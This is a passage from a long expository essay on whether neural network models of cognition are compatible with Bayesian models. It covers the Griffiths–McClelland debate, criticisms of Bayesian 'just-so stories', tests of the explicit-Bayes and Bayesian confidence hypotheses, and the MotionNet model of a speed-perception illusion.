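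A separate module then applies Bayes' rule to what the network has learned. Kharratzadeh and Shultz show that disrupting connection weights can make this system neglect base rates, as people sometimes do. In the earlier example of grey clouds, if damage made the priors for sun, rain and fire equal, the posterior for a forest fire would rise from 0.05 to 0.47, the same as for rain. Here the mechanism explains an error that the ideal solution does not predict. Because one module carries out Bayes' rule, the model is also a neural version of the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, which shows that building a model from neuron-like units does not determine which procedure it uses.

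### Grammars and programs as descriptions of inductive bias

The compatibility argument is hardest to make for Bayesian models of language and reasoning. Estimating a height takes only a few numbers, but these models usually define their hypotheses with grammars, computer programs, logical formulas or causal graphs (diagrams of which things affect which). An ordinary network contains only weights and the activity of its units. If the grammar in a Bayesian model is meant to describe something in the head, and the head contains only such a network, the two accounts conflict.

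Griffiths and his co-authors answer that the main use of these structures is to specify inductive biases. Suppose a learner sees the strings ab, aabb and aaabbb, all from an unknown language in which neither letter occurs more than five times in a string. An equal-numbers rule permits some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which gives 5 possible strings. A looser rule permits any number of a's followed by any number of b's, which gives 25. If every permitted string is equally probable, the likelihood of the three examples is (1/5)³ = 0.008 under the equal-numbers rule and (1/25)³ = 0.000064 under the looser one. Even if the looser rule starts with a prior of 0.8, the equal-numbers rule ends with a posterior of about 0.97, so the learner will expect strings like aaaabbbb and be surprised by aaabb.

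As a description of the problem and its solution, this model implies only that a good learner generalises from the three examples to aaaabbbb. The two rules are a compact way of stating that preference. A network that generalises in the same way has the same inductive bias, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a rule. Compatibility then depends on whether networks can acquire the biases that symbolic models describe.

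This interpretation removes the conflict, but it also means that a grammar-based model can predict behaviour very well without being evidence that people have grammars in their heads. Griffiths and colleagues had not fully accepted this in 2010. They described the structures as abstractions that a brain could implement in implicit and approximate ways, but in the same article they maintained that some inferences "seem to rely on explicit representations" and that structured models had advantages that connectionist models lacked.

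### What network success takes away from symbols

Fifteen years later, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues made the concession openly in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). Psychologists had long inferred from three features of human thought that the mind manipulates symbols. People recombine familiar parts in new ways (compositionality), so anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". They produce and understand new sentences (productivity). And they learn from few examples, which requires strong inductive biases. The inference depended on the assumption that only a symbol system could do these things.

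About 67 per cent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a neural language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure found in none of its training sentences. With meta-learning, a small neural network can learn a new formal language from a few examples. Neural networks can even model human behaviour better than a purely symbolic system can, because people often depart from strict rules. In both people and language models, for instance, knowledge of the world interferes with judgements about whether an argument is logically valid.

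Griffiths and colleagues conclude that evidence of this traditional kind no longer supports symbols at the algorithmic level, and that defending them there requires new evidence. They still regard symbols as useful at the computational level, partly because the networks with these abilities were all trained on the products of symbolic systems, such as natural language, computer code and mathematics. Knowing which symbolic system such a network approximates helps explain why it behaves as it does.

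Showing that a network can produce a behaviour without built-in symbols removes a reason for believing in mental symbols, but it is not evidence that people lack them. The network might also have developed something like a symbol system during training. Griffiths and colleagues expect the truth to lie between a network that simply implements a symbol system and one that has nothing resembling it.

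The comparison with people is also incomplete because a large language model trains on trillions of words, whereas a child hears or reads roughly 10 to 100 million. Language models trained on that smaller amount were much less impressive. Large models also train on billions of lines of computer code, which children don't grow up with. It remains open whether a network could develop the same abilities from a child's experience.

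The 2025 paper also warns that a formalism does not belong to any one level of analysis. Logic and Bayes' rule can each describe the correct answer to a problem, or serve as a hypothesis about the steps a person goes through to solve it. So one has to establish which kind of claim the modeller was making before asking whether a network's success threatens a Bayesian model.

### The connectionist reply: structure emerges

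Connectionists accept that Bayesian structures can approximate what people do, but they doubt that the approximation explains much. McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues (2010), in *Letting structure emerge*, compared the mind to an anthill. Ants carry grains of dirt outside when certain gases build up in the nest. The by-product is an elaborate network of passages that looks as if the ants had followed a blueprint. The researchers argued that grammars and taxonomies are likewise descriptions of what simple processes produce, "sometimes helpful but often misleading".

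The article appeared in the same issue of *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* as the one by Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, and each group replied to the other. One of their central disagreements concerned people's knowledge of animals and other things. In one set of experiments, people learned that horses, cows and dolphins had some property and judged whether all mammals had it. A Bayesian model that arranged animals in a tree predicted these judgements better than one that placed them in a two-dimensional space. For judgements about objects found near American cities, the two-dimensional model predicted better. Griffiths and colleagues took this as evidence that people use different representations for different subjects, and that modellers should be free to try them all.

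McClelland and colleagues objected that no tidy structure fits what people know. Predatory birds, fish and mammals share some properties despite sitting on different branches of the tree, and their prey also share properties across branches. A connectionist network does not require a choice between a tree and another structure. Training on pairs such as "canary" and "can" adjusts its weights until it activates the right completions: move, grow, fly and sing. During training, it separates plants from animals first, then one kind of animal from another. It also makes recognisable mistakes, such as calling a goat a dog for a while if it has been trained on many more dogs than goats.

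This objection is compatible with premise 3, which requires only a reasonable approximation. McClelland's group questioned whether the approximation is close enough to be useful, and whether it directs attention to the wrong things. Their best example of misdirection is a mistake babies make. An experimenter repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and lets a baby of 8 to 10 months retrieve it. Then the experimenter hides it in a new place, B, in full view. After a short delay, the baby reaches for A. The traditional explanation is that babies do not yet believe that objects exist independently of their own actions.

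An alternative model uses a field of activity to represent possible directions of reach, influenced by what the baby has just seen and by the memory of previous reaches. It contains no beliefs about objects. The model correctly predicted that babies would sometimes reach back to A even when no toy was hidden, and that they would stop making the mistake if their posture changed before the final trial. If the mistake came from what babies believe about hidden objects, there would be no obvious reason for posture to affect it.

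McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian modellers had not paid much attention to this task, so it does not refute any model those modellers had proposed. A Bayesian could also redescribe the problem as choosing a direction of reach, with past reaches supplying the prior. But researchers identified this as the relevant problem by studying the mechanism, and if a modeller picks the wrong problem, the ideal solution to it does not explain the behaviour.

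Another of their examples is an experiment on learning which events predict which. People made the correct causal inferences when they had plenty of time to make explicit predictions. When they had to respond very quickly to events with the same probabilities, they seemed to learn by something more like a gradual adjustment of connection weights. The ideal solution is the same in both conditions. Griffiths and colleagues replied that they saw no inconsistency in different task demands engaging different mechanisms. That is fair, but if the fast responses are far from the ideal, they count as a conflict under premise 3, and the Bayesian model applies only to the slow ones.

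Griffiths's side objected in turn that most connectionist networks are vastly simpler than real neural circuits, so a modeller who starts with the mechanism may start with the wrong one. Small changes in how the units work could also produce very different behaviour in a large network. And when a network does solve a problem, its designers may have no idea why. A Bayesian model's assumptions are explicit, which makes a wrong one easier to find and change.

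Some of the 2010 arguments are now out of date. Griffiths and colleagues wrote that a child who thinks dolphins are fish might rearrange many beliefs after hearing a single sentence from a knowledgeable adult, and that a connectionist model cannot easily do this. Large language models can now change their answers in response to a single sentence without any change to their weights. Griffiths and colleagues also judged that, of the approaches psychologists had considered, structured statistical models came closest to human performance in language, vision and reasoning. Large language models have since overturned that judgement. McClelland and colleagues had also disputed the claim about children, arguing that people can memorise an isolated fact at once but that deep changes in concepts take years. The success of language models does not resolve that disagreement, which is about human development.

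*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay by a cognitive scientist, restates the connectionist position with evidence from recent AI. On this view, people are good at recognising patterns but poor at logic. They write equations and programs to compensate, and with practice they partly internalise these tools. The same scientist once taught people some elementary group theory through worked examples, then tested whether they could infer the formal rules. They performed near chance.

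AI systems have followed a similar course in mathematics. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked in the formal language Lean, and people translated the problems for it. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. In 2026, a general-purpose language model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem open for almost 90 years. These results are strong evidence that even highly formal work does not require a built-in symbol system. They are much weaker evidence about how human mathematicians think, because another kind of system could reach the same results differently.

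### Tenenbaum's alternative: minds write and run models

Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the 2010 reply to the connectionists, now takes the other side of the compatibility argument. In *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), he proposes that minds actually build structured probabilistic models and reason with them. These models are probabilistic programs, computer programs that include random choices and can work backwards from an outcome to its probable causes. On this account, programs are part of the mental process as well as a convenient way to describe inductive bias.

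Nobody could store one program covering everything they know, let alone run it. Tenenbaum and his colleagues suggest that people instead write a small program for each situation, containing only what seems relevant, and discard it afterwards. They call this a model synthesis architecture. Their prototype uses a language model to translate a description into fragments of code, recall relevant background knowledge and assemble a program. Ordinary probabilistic inference then produces the answer.

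They tested the prototype on stories about sports such as canoe racing, in which people judge how strong each athlete is from the results. In a simplified version of such a program, every athlete is equally likely to be strong (2 points) or weak (1 point), the pair with more points wins, and a coin decides ties. Suppose Sam and Kay beat Val and Gale. The probability of this result is 0.69 if Sam is strong and 0.31 if Sam is weak, so the posterior probability that Sam is strong is 0.69. Suppose we then learn that Kay barely slept and was worth only 1 point that day. Sam now deserves more of the credit because Kay could contribute less. The probabilities of winning become 0.5 and 0.125, and the posterior rises to 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

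The second judgement requires a variable, tiredness, that was not in the original program. To test this ability, the researchers asked one group of people to invent new facts of this kind, such as that an athlete had just taken an energy drink, and gave these facts to another group who were judging the athletes. Tenenbaum reports that the prototype's judgements matched people's much more closely than did those of a language model reasoning in words alone.

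In related work on physical reasoning, a program that simulates falling blocks predicted people's judgements about whether towers would stay up. When a language model turned a verbal description of red and yellow blocks on a table into a simulation, the program predicted almost as well which colour people expected to fall off if someone bumped the table. The program had not been trained on judgements of this kind.

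These results show that a system of this design can reproduce some flexible human reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that people reason this way. The evidence is that the model's answers match people's, which is insufficient for claims about mental processes according to the 2025 paper on symbols. The comparison was also with particular language models, and a better one might close the gap. In addition, a neural network performs much of the prototype's work, including selecting what is relevant. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and its resemblance to the brain a chief open question.

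If Tenenbaum is right, Bayesian accounts are in a stronger position than the compatibility argument needs, but the division of labour between them and network models no longer holds, because a network that reached the same judgements without building any program would be wrong about the process. On the connectionist side, McClelland and colleagues leave some room for both views. They list as an open question when people truly select among explicit hypotheses and when they only adjust their connections gradually. The contrast between slow and fast causal learning suggests that the answer may depend on the task.

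### Networks that answer "why" questions

Premise 2 places networks at the lower levels, but researchers also use them to study goals and reasons. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, point out that neuroscientists have made progress on how brains perform their tasks but less often ask why brains work as they do. Researchers can now optimise networks for human-like tasks and so investigate whether a feature of the mind results from optimisation for a particular task.

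Neural networks can help explain behaviour at the computational level. Suppose someone wants to know why people usually trust sight more than touch when judging size. They could train some networks in a simulated world where sight is more precise, and others in a world where touch is. If only the networks from the first world favoured sight, this would suggest that people favour sight because it is more precise than touch.

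Connectionists have long made a similar point. McClelland and colleagues say they give equal weight to function, algorithm and implementation, and that studying mechanisms can reveal which functions matter. In one of their examples, a typical connectionist network that learns new information quickly tends to overwrite what it already knows. Codes in which very few units are active avoid this, but they make it harder to learn general patterns. McClelland and two other researchers therefore proposed in 1995 that the brain has two memory systems, with the hippocampus storing new experiences quickly and the neocortex extracting patterns slowly. An analysis that began with the ideal solution would have had no reason to divide memory in two, because the conflict between storing new experiences quickly and learning general patterns comes from the mechanism.

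Marr's own scheme gives little account of upward influences of this kind. French and Thomas (2015), in *Interactive effects of explicit emergent structure*, observe that his analysis mostly starts with abstract concepts and works down to hardware, and that it largely omits the idea that an algorithm might emerge from the activity of neurons.

Without a clean division between levels, a network and a Bayesian model can be different explanations of the same behaviour. Once the networks of Raventós and colleagues had trained on enough different tasks, a Bayesian model that took its prior from the training set would have mispredicted how they handled new ones. A different prior fits their behaviour well, but the explanation of why they behaved as if they had it depends on the number of training tasks and the networks' inductive bias. The explanation of why people behave as if they had a particular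 prior could likewise depend on their experience and inductive biases.

Premise 2 is therefore true of many network models but not all. The weaker form of the argument still shows that a network's success does not automatically count against a Bayesian model. Whether it does in a particular case depends on what each model is supposed to explain.

### Compatible with which Bayesian model?

Compatibility is also much easier to achieve than correctness, because a network can learn to approximate a wide range of priors, including many that no human has. In the earlier line-fitting example, two systems trained on different stimuli gave estimates of 66 and 72 for the same measurement. Each matched the Bayesian solution for its own training set, so each satisfies premise 4. But the two Bayesian models give different estimates, so at most one can describe a given person.

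Even a network that reproduces people's average answers perfectly may not show which Bayesian model is right. For example, one observer might have a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 5, while another has standard deviations of 20 and 10. Both give the measurement a weight of 0.8. If their priors have the same mean, their average answers to every stimulus are identical, so a network that predicts only average answers is compatible with both. The observers differ in how much their answers to the same stimulus vary, with a standard deviation of 4 for the first and 8 for the second.

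The compatibility argument answers one objection to Bayesian models but doesn't directly support any of them. Direct support has to come from predictions that could have failed, such as the weights Ernst and Banks derived from their single-sense measurements. A network that learned the same weights would not have weakened their evidence and could not have replaced those measurements.

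## What would count against a Bayesian model

Bayesian models are hard to falsify because, by Wald's theorem, almost any sensible behaviour is optimal for some prior. A modeller who chooses the prior, the likelihood and the cost function after seeing the data can usually find a combination that fits. In 2011 and 2012, several psychologists argued that much Bayesian research on the mind had been done this way.

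### Explanations built around the data

Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles without reference to psychological or neural processes. They compared this approach with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. In their view, such models had few constraints, especially since modellers seldom measured the environment their priors described. Bayes' rule itself is simple, but the list of hypotheses and the shortcuts for calculating an answer contain strong assumptions. Modellers often left unclear which of these were claims about the mind.

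Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, supported a similar charge with examples, including one from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but the vast majority jump early. Earlier researchers had explained jumping early as optimal under an unexpected cost function, in which a keeper feels worse about conceding a goal while standing still.

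Suppose a keeper saves 30 per cent of penalties by waiting and 15 per cent by jumping early. If every goal conceded counts as a loss of 1, waiting is better, with an expected loss of 0.70 against 0.85. If a goal conceded while standing still counts as 1.3, the expected loss from waiting rises to 0.91 and jumping is better. A modeller who sets these values after seeing what keepers do can therefore call either choice optimal.

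Another example is the Wason task, in which people see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Many choose the 2, which cannot break the rule, and few choose the 7, which can. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that the A and the 2 are the most informative choices if both symbols are rare. But when other researchers applied the model to 65 experiments on judging whether conclusions follow from "if" statements, it fitted only if the things mentioned in the statements were common. Oaksford and Chater replied that people treat the rule as a conjecture in one task and as an assertion in the other. That may be true, but they had to add this assumption to account for the data.

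A Bayesian model of reading changed in a similar way. Its prior for each word was originally the word's frequency. People also recognise words faster if they learned them early in life, and the model's author suggested that the prior could include this too. A later version let a brief flash of a word temporarily raise that word's prior, to explain why the flash speeds recognition. Bowers and Davis objected to the claim that the model's behaviour followed entirely from the requirement to make optimal decisions, not to the practice of revising a model.

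Some researchers have argued that models at the computational level are harder to refute because they predict less. These models usually don't predict response times or the effects of brain damage. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* raises a related concern about how Bayesian researchers select the tasks and models they report.

### Models and frameworks

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that the critics had confused models with frameworks. A model makes specific assumptions about a specific phenomenon, and experiments can refute it. A framework supplies the tools for building models. No single experiment can refute the Bayesian framework, just as none can refute connectionism, the germ theory of disease or evolution by natural selection. Researchers abandon a framework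 when its models need constant patching and stop producing successful new predictions.

Griffiths and his co-authors also pointed out in their reply that connectionists can choose a network's design, learning rule, starting weights and training set. A Bayesian's choices may seem more suspicious only because the modeller has to state them openly. Griffiths's group also denied that Bayesian modellers usually aim to show that people are optimal. Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, had already told Jones and Love that the "Bayesian Fundamentalism" they attacked did not exist.

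In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?* (2012), Bowers and Davis said they had disputed the claim that Bayesian models were less flexible than others, but had never claimed that they were more flexible. They added that a different set of priors and likelihoods would often fit the same data equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one set.

The reply rebuts the charge that Bayesian models are uniquely unfalsifiable, but it does not justify the model's explanation of how goalkeepers jump for penalties. That explanation needs separate evidence about the cost function, such as keepers' ratings of how bad each kind of goal feels, collected before anyone fits the model to their jumps.

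Even measuring the prior may not show how people reach their answers. In a 2006 experiment, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked students to predict the life span of a man who was 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from real life spans, and the students' predictions often matched the Bayesian model's. Two years later, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei fitted the data equally well with a heuristic that used only two remembered cases for each prediction. The Bayesian model then did better than this heuristic in new experiments, although Bowers and Davis considered the heuristic too weak an alternative.

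### Different observers with the same average answers

The two observers in the earlier example gave the same average answers. The precise observer had measurement noise of 5 and a prior of 10 (both standard deviations), and the noisy observer had 10 and 20. Testing more stimuli would not distinguish their average answers, because the weight on the measurement depends only on the ratio of the prior's standard deviation to the noise's, which is 2 for both observers. A modeller who fits only average answers could therefore estimate a prior of any width, provided the estimated noise is half as wide.

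The two observers can be told apart by the spread of their answers to one repeated stimulus. This spread equals the weight, 0.8, times the noise, which gives 4 for the precise observer and 8 for the noisy one. With only 20 answers from each, the typical error in these estimates is about 0.6 and 1.3, small enough to distinguish them. From a spread of 4 and a slope of 0.8, the modeller can then calculate that the noise is 4 / 0.8 = 5, and therefore that the prior has a standard deviation of 10.

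This only partly solves the problem, because answers also vary for other reasons. If the precise observer's hand adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 6.9 when marking the answer, the standard deviation of the answers is √(16 + 48) = 8, the same as the noisy observer's. The experimenter can estimate the hand's error by asking for responses to a clearly visible target, or measure the sensory noise in a separate discrimination task.

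Changing the prior is an even better test. Suppose the experimenter doubles the standard deviation of the stimuli from 10 to 20 but keeps the image quality the same. Once the precise observer has learned the new range, the weight should rise from 0.8 to 400 / 425, or about 0.94. The modeller can predict this without fitting any new parameters. If the person's weight stayed at 0.8, that would count against the model.

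Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, ran an experiment of this type on how people estimate the percentage of dots that are a certain colour. People tend to overestimate small percentages and underestimate large ones. The researchers fitted a model with two flexible parts, a prior and a curve describing how precisely people represent each percentage, then ran a new experiment in which the true percentages clustered around two values. The fitted prior followed the new distribution, while the fitted precision kept its earlier shape, highest near 0 and 100 per cent. Either part could have fitted almost any single set of answers. The new experiment is informative because changing the stimuli should affect the prior but not the precision.

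### How the mechanism affects the fitted prior

These calculations assume that a person reports the mean of the posterior. Griffiths and colleagues note that in many experiments people's answers are instead distributed as if each were a random draw from the posterior. Drawing a single sample can be sensible if more samples take effort and greater accuracy brings little benefit.

Suppose the precise observer answers in this way. The posterior's variance of 20 adds to the variance of 16 caused by measurement noise, so the standard deviation of the answers rises from 4 to √36 = 6, while their average stays the same. A modeller who wrongly assumes that the observer reports posterior means will infer standard deviations of 6 / 0.8 = 7.5 for the noise and 15 for the prior, when the correct figures are 5 and 10.

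Bonawitz and Griffiths (2026), in *Considering psychological mechanisms can change the interpretation of Bayesian models*, make the general point that recovering someone's prior from their answers requires some assumption about how a posterior becomes an answer, even though one can state a Bayesian model without saying how people carry it out. This weakens a strict separation between Marr's levels. In this example, measuring the sensory noise separately would expose the mistake, since the result would be 5 instead of 7.5.

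### The explicit-Bayes hypothesis

Bowers and Davis distinguished between researchers who use Bayesian models only as a benchmark and those who believe the mind actually multiplies priors by likelihoods. Griffiths and his co-authors doubted that anyone held the second view as Bowers and Davis defined it. In *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, Xue and Rahnev (2026) propose to test a version of it anyway. A model meets their criterion if it applies Bayes' rule, even with the wrong prior, the wrong rewards or an error in any other quantity that enters the rule. They reject broader criteria, such as whether a model represents uncertainty, because too many models would qualify.

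Amortised inference generally fails this criterion. The prior-data fitted networks of Müller and colleagues, for instance, acquired a prior from their training datasets, but nobody programmed them to multiply a prior by a likelihood when a new case arrives. Some sampling models also fail it. In one that Griffiths and colleagues describe, people store examples of past events and recall those that resemble the present one. The stored examples act as the prior and similarity as the likelihood, but those terms are needed only to prove that the procedure approximates Bayesian inference. The procedure itself uses only memory and similarity. Xue and Rahnev still regard such models as Bayesian at the computational level.

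Parpart, Jones and Love (two of whom had written the 2011 critique) argued in 2018 that even simple heuristics amount to Bayesian inference under extreme priors. One such heuristic uses only the most informative clue and ignores the rest. Suppose someone estimates from experience that a second clue deserves a weight of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.1. A prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the weight to 0.15. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.01, the weight is only 0.003, and it approaches zero as the standard deviation does. A person who ignores the clue therefore behaves like a Bayesian who was certain in advance that it was worthless. This helps explain when the heuristic will work, which is when the other clues add little, but it is not evidence that the person calculated anything with a prior.

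To test the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, Xue and Rahnev suggest a task in which people judge whether a striped patch tilts left or right. The experimenter would combine four priors, four reward structures and four levels of contrast, making 64 conditions. The task is simple enough to limit the number of plausible models, and with so many conditions, those models should make different predictions.

One condition would not be enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the evidence a person receives from a patch is a number with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, centred on −d/2 for left and +d/2 for right. Higher contrast makes d larger. For evidence x, the likelihood ratio in favour of right is e to the power d × x. If left is three times as common as right and the rewards are equal, the Bayesian rule is to answer "right" only when x exceeds ln 3 / d. When d is 1, this threshold is 1.10,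 and a person who has learned by trial and error to use a threshold of 1.10 will give identical answers. If d rises to 2, the Bayesian threshold falls to 0.55, and a person who keeps the old one will answer "left" too often. Changing the rewards provides another check, because if correct "right" answers earn three times as much as correct "left" ones, the reward exactly cancels the prior and the threshold should be 0.

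The result of the proposed test depends on which models the researcher includes, and a better model might later reverse it. A network trained on all 64 conditions could also learn the correct thresholds without applying Bayes' rule, and its answers would match those of an explicit calculation. Xue and Rahnev accept that when two models give identical outputs, the data support neither over the other. Researchers could improve the test by training people on some combinations of prior, reward and contrast, then giving them new ones without feedback. People should respond correctly to the new combinations immediately if they calculate the thresholds using Bayes' rule, but not if they learned each threshold separately.

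Computational-level models do not specify a procedure, so even repeated failure of the hypothesis would not refute them. Xue and Rahnev say that if the hypothesis keeps failing, researchers should treat these models as ideal or abstract descriptions of cognition.

### Is confidence a probability?

Most of the evidence on the explicit-Bayes hypothesis comes from experiments on confidence. According to the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, a person's confidence in a decision reflects the posterior probability that it is correct. Some researchers treat this as the definition of confidence. In *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, Adler and Ma (2018) argue that it should be a testable claim instead, because people can rate their confidence meaningfully without learning any definition.

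Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested the claim with three options. Participants saw three clouds of coloured dots and one black dot. They imagined looking down on three groups of people in coloured shirts, decided which group the black dot belonged to, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers compared three ways of deriving confidence from the posterior:

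- The Max model uses the probability of the chosen group. This is the Bayesian confidence hypothesis.
- The Difference model uses the gap between the best and second-best groups.
- The Entropy model uses the overall uncertainty across all three groups.

Suppose the three posterior probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for one dot, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The Max model predicts equal confidence for both. The Difference model predicts more confidence about the second dot, where the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.25 instead of 0.05. The Entropy model predicts more confidence about the first, because one group is almost ruled out. With only two options, all three models would rank the cases in the same order, so an experiment could not distinguish them.

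Li and Ma found that the Difference model fitted best by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. Summed over participants, it beat the Max model by 391 points in the first experiment and by 541 in the second, which used other arrangements of the groups. The advantage was 100 points in a third experiment, where participants were told the right answer after every trial. The Entropy model fitted much worse in all three experiments.

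This result counts against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, but not against the explicit-Bayes hypothesis. All three models calculate a posterior with Bayes' rule and differ only in how they use it. Li and Ma also tried heuristic models that never calculate a posterior, and these fitted the data no better than the Difference model.

Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, went further and compared Bayesian confidence with confidence based directly on the strength of the evidence. Their test relies on changes in difficulty. In the patch example, with left and right equally common, the same evidence means different things at different levels of difficulty:

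| Difficulty | Odds of being correct when the evidence is 1 | Evidence needed for odds of 2.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (d = 0.5) | 1.6 to 1 | 2 |
| Medium (d = 1) | 2.7 to 1 | 1 |
| Easy (d = 2) | 7.4 to 1 | 0.5 |

If people base confidence on the probability of being correct and know how difficult each trial is, they should need much less evidence for a given rating on easy trials than on hard ones. If they base it on raw evidence, they should need the same amount on every trial, and would therefore give the same rating to decisions with a 62 per cent chance of being correct and to decisions with an 88 per cent chance.

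The first experiment reanalysed data from 20 people, each of whom had judged the tilt of 2,800 patterns at three levels of contrast. The researchers calculated how much each boundary between confidence ratings moved between hard and easy trials, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.09 when they expressed the boundaries as amounts of evidence and 0.44 when they expressed them as log odds. People therefore kept their boundaries nearly fixed in terms of evidence, contrary to the Bayesian prediction.

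Xue and colleagues also fitted eight pairs of models, varying their assumptions about random lapses, noise in the confidence ratings, and symmetry between left and right. In every pair, the evidence-based model fitted better than the Bayesian one, by an average of 2,122 AIC points summed over participants. The best evidence-based model also fitted each of the 20 participants better than the best Bayesian model did.

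Participants in that experiment had to guess the difficulty from the contrast. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which they told participants the difficulty of each trial, and a third in which they kept it constant for 120 trials at a time. Both gave the same overall result. These results are strong evidence that people do not accurately convert evidence into probabilities in these tasks. The ratings differ from the Bayesian ones, so the results count against a computational-level model of confidence as well as a proposed procedure.

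The 2024 study tested the hypothesis that people have correct knowledge of the task and calculate correctly. Its result is weaker evidence against the broader explicit-Bayes hypothesis, which allows people to use wrong quantities in Bayes' rule. For example, someone might apply the rule on every trial but always assume medium difficulty. For this person, odds of 2.7 to 1 would correspond to an evidence level of 1 in every condition, exactly as the evidence-based model predicts.

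Other studies favour Bayesian accounts. In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (2015), Aitchison, Bang and colleagues found that confidence overwhelmingly followed the Bayesian strategy when people first made a decision and then rated it. When people did both at once, a heuristic better explained the confidence of about half of them. How people judge their confidence may therefore depend on how the experimenter asks for it. *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference* reports that people's confidence rose with the Bayesian probability that they had correctly identified one of four patterns of motion. This is weaker support, because confidence based on raw evidence would probably rise too.

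*Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) studied monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and then bet on their decisions. A Bayesian model of an observer with incomplete knowledge of the task predicted the animals' confidence. It also reproduced known mismatches between confidence and accuracy, such as overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. Inaccurate confidence alone therefore does not rule out Bayesian inference.

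But if modellers may assume whatever mistaken beliefs fit the ratings, they regain the freedom that Bowers and Davis criticised. To prevent this, an experimenter could ask people before each block of trials how many answers they expect to get right. An unbiased observer would be correct on about 60 per cent of trials when d is 0.5 and 84 per cent when d is 2. If people predicted these figures accurately but still required the same amount of evidence for a given confidence rating at both levels of difficulty, mistaken beliefs about difficulty could not explain their ratings.

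## Perceptual illusions that trained networks reproduce

A striped pattern drifting across a screen looks slower when its contrast is low, that is, when its light and dark stripes differ little in brightness. Bayesian modellers explain this illusion by a prior expectation that things move slowly, which influences people more when the pattern is hard to see. In 2020 two Cambridge researchers trained a neural network that showed the same illusion, although slow and fast motion were equally common in its training. They concluded that the modellers had the wrong prior and tested this conclusion on people.

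### The expectation of slow motion

Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson set out the Bayesian explanation in 2002. Their observer model makes noisy measurements of motion in small regions of the image and has a Gaussian prior centred on zero speed. Low contrast makes the measurements noisier, so the prior pulls the estimated speed further towards zero.

The size of the pull is easy to calculate if the logarithm of the prior is roughly a straight line near the speed in question. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, use this approximation, which they took from a 2006 model by Alan Stocker and Simoncelli. For a speed v, a measurement m with noise of standard deviation σ, and a prior whose logarithm has slope a,

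log posterior = −(v − m)² / (2σ²) + a × v + constant

The posterior probability is greatest at v = m + a × σ², where m is the measured speed, a is the slope of the log prior, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The slope is negative because faster speeds are less probable, so the estimate is too low by an amount that grows with the variance.

Suppose a is −0.2 and a pattern moves at 4 degrees of visual angle per second (a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length). If σ is 0.5 at high contrast, the average estimate is 3.95 degrees per second. If σ is 1.5 at low contrast, it is 3.55. The low-contrast pattern would have to move at 4.4 degrees per second to look as fast as the high-contrast one. Experimenters measure the illusion by finding pairs of speeds that look equal.

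The prior also explains why a narrow, faint rhombus moving horizontally seems to move diagonally. Each edge alone is compatible with many velocities, because motion along an edge is invisible. Only the true velocity fits both edges exactly, but a slower, diagonal velocity fits them almost as well, and at low contrast the prior makes the slower velocity more probable. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) lists several other motion illusions that the 2002 model explains, at least qualitatively.

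Stocker and Simoncelli inferred each person's prior over speeds from choices between pairs of moving patterns. At high speeds these priors fell off more gradually than a Gaussian, and their shapes varied considerably between people. Researchers commonly assumed that people acquire the prior by living in a world where most things are still or slow. This is hard to check, because the speeds of images on the retina depend on how the eyes, head and body move as well as how objects move.

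### MotionNet

In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a network called MotionNet to identify the direction and speed of motion in short image sequences. They made six-frame sequences by sliding a window of 32 × 32 pixels across 200 photographs in eight directions and at eight speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame. Each of the 64 combinations had 1,000 sequences, and the network trained on 70 per cent of the 64,000 total. Every speed was equally common, so the training set contained no slow-speed prior of the kind that Weiss and his colleagues had proposed.

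MotionNet is small enough to inspect. It has a single hidden layer of 128 filters, each sensitive to a particular pattern of light and dark moving across a few pixels, and 64 output units, one for each combination of direction and speed. It classified about 80 per cent of new sequences correctly, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. On clips from a realistic film of a drive through a city, which contained more complicated motion, it was correct about 50 per cent of the time.

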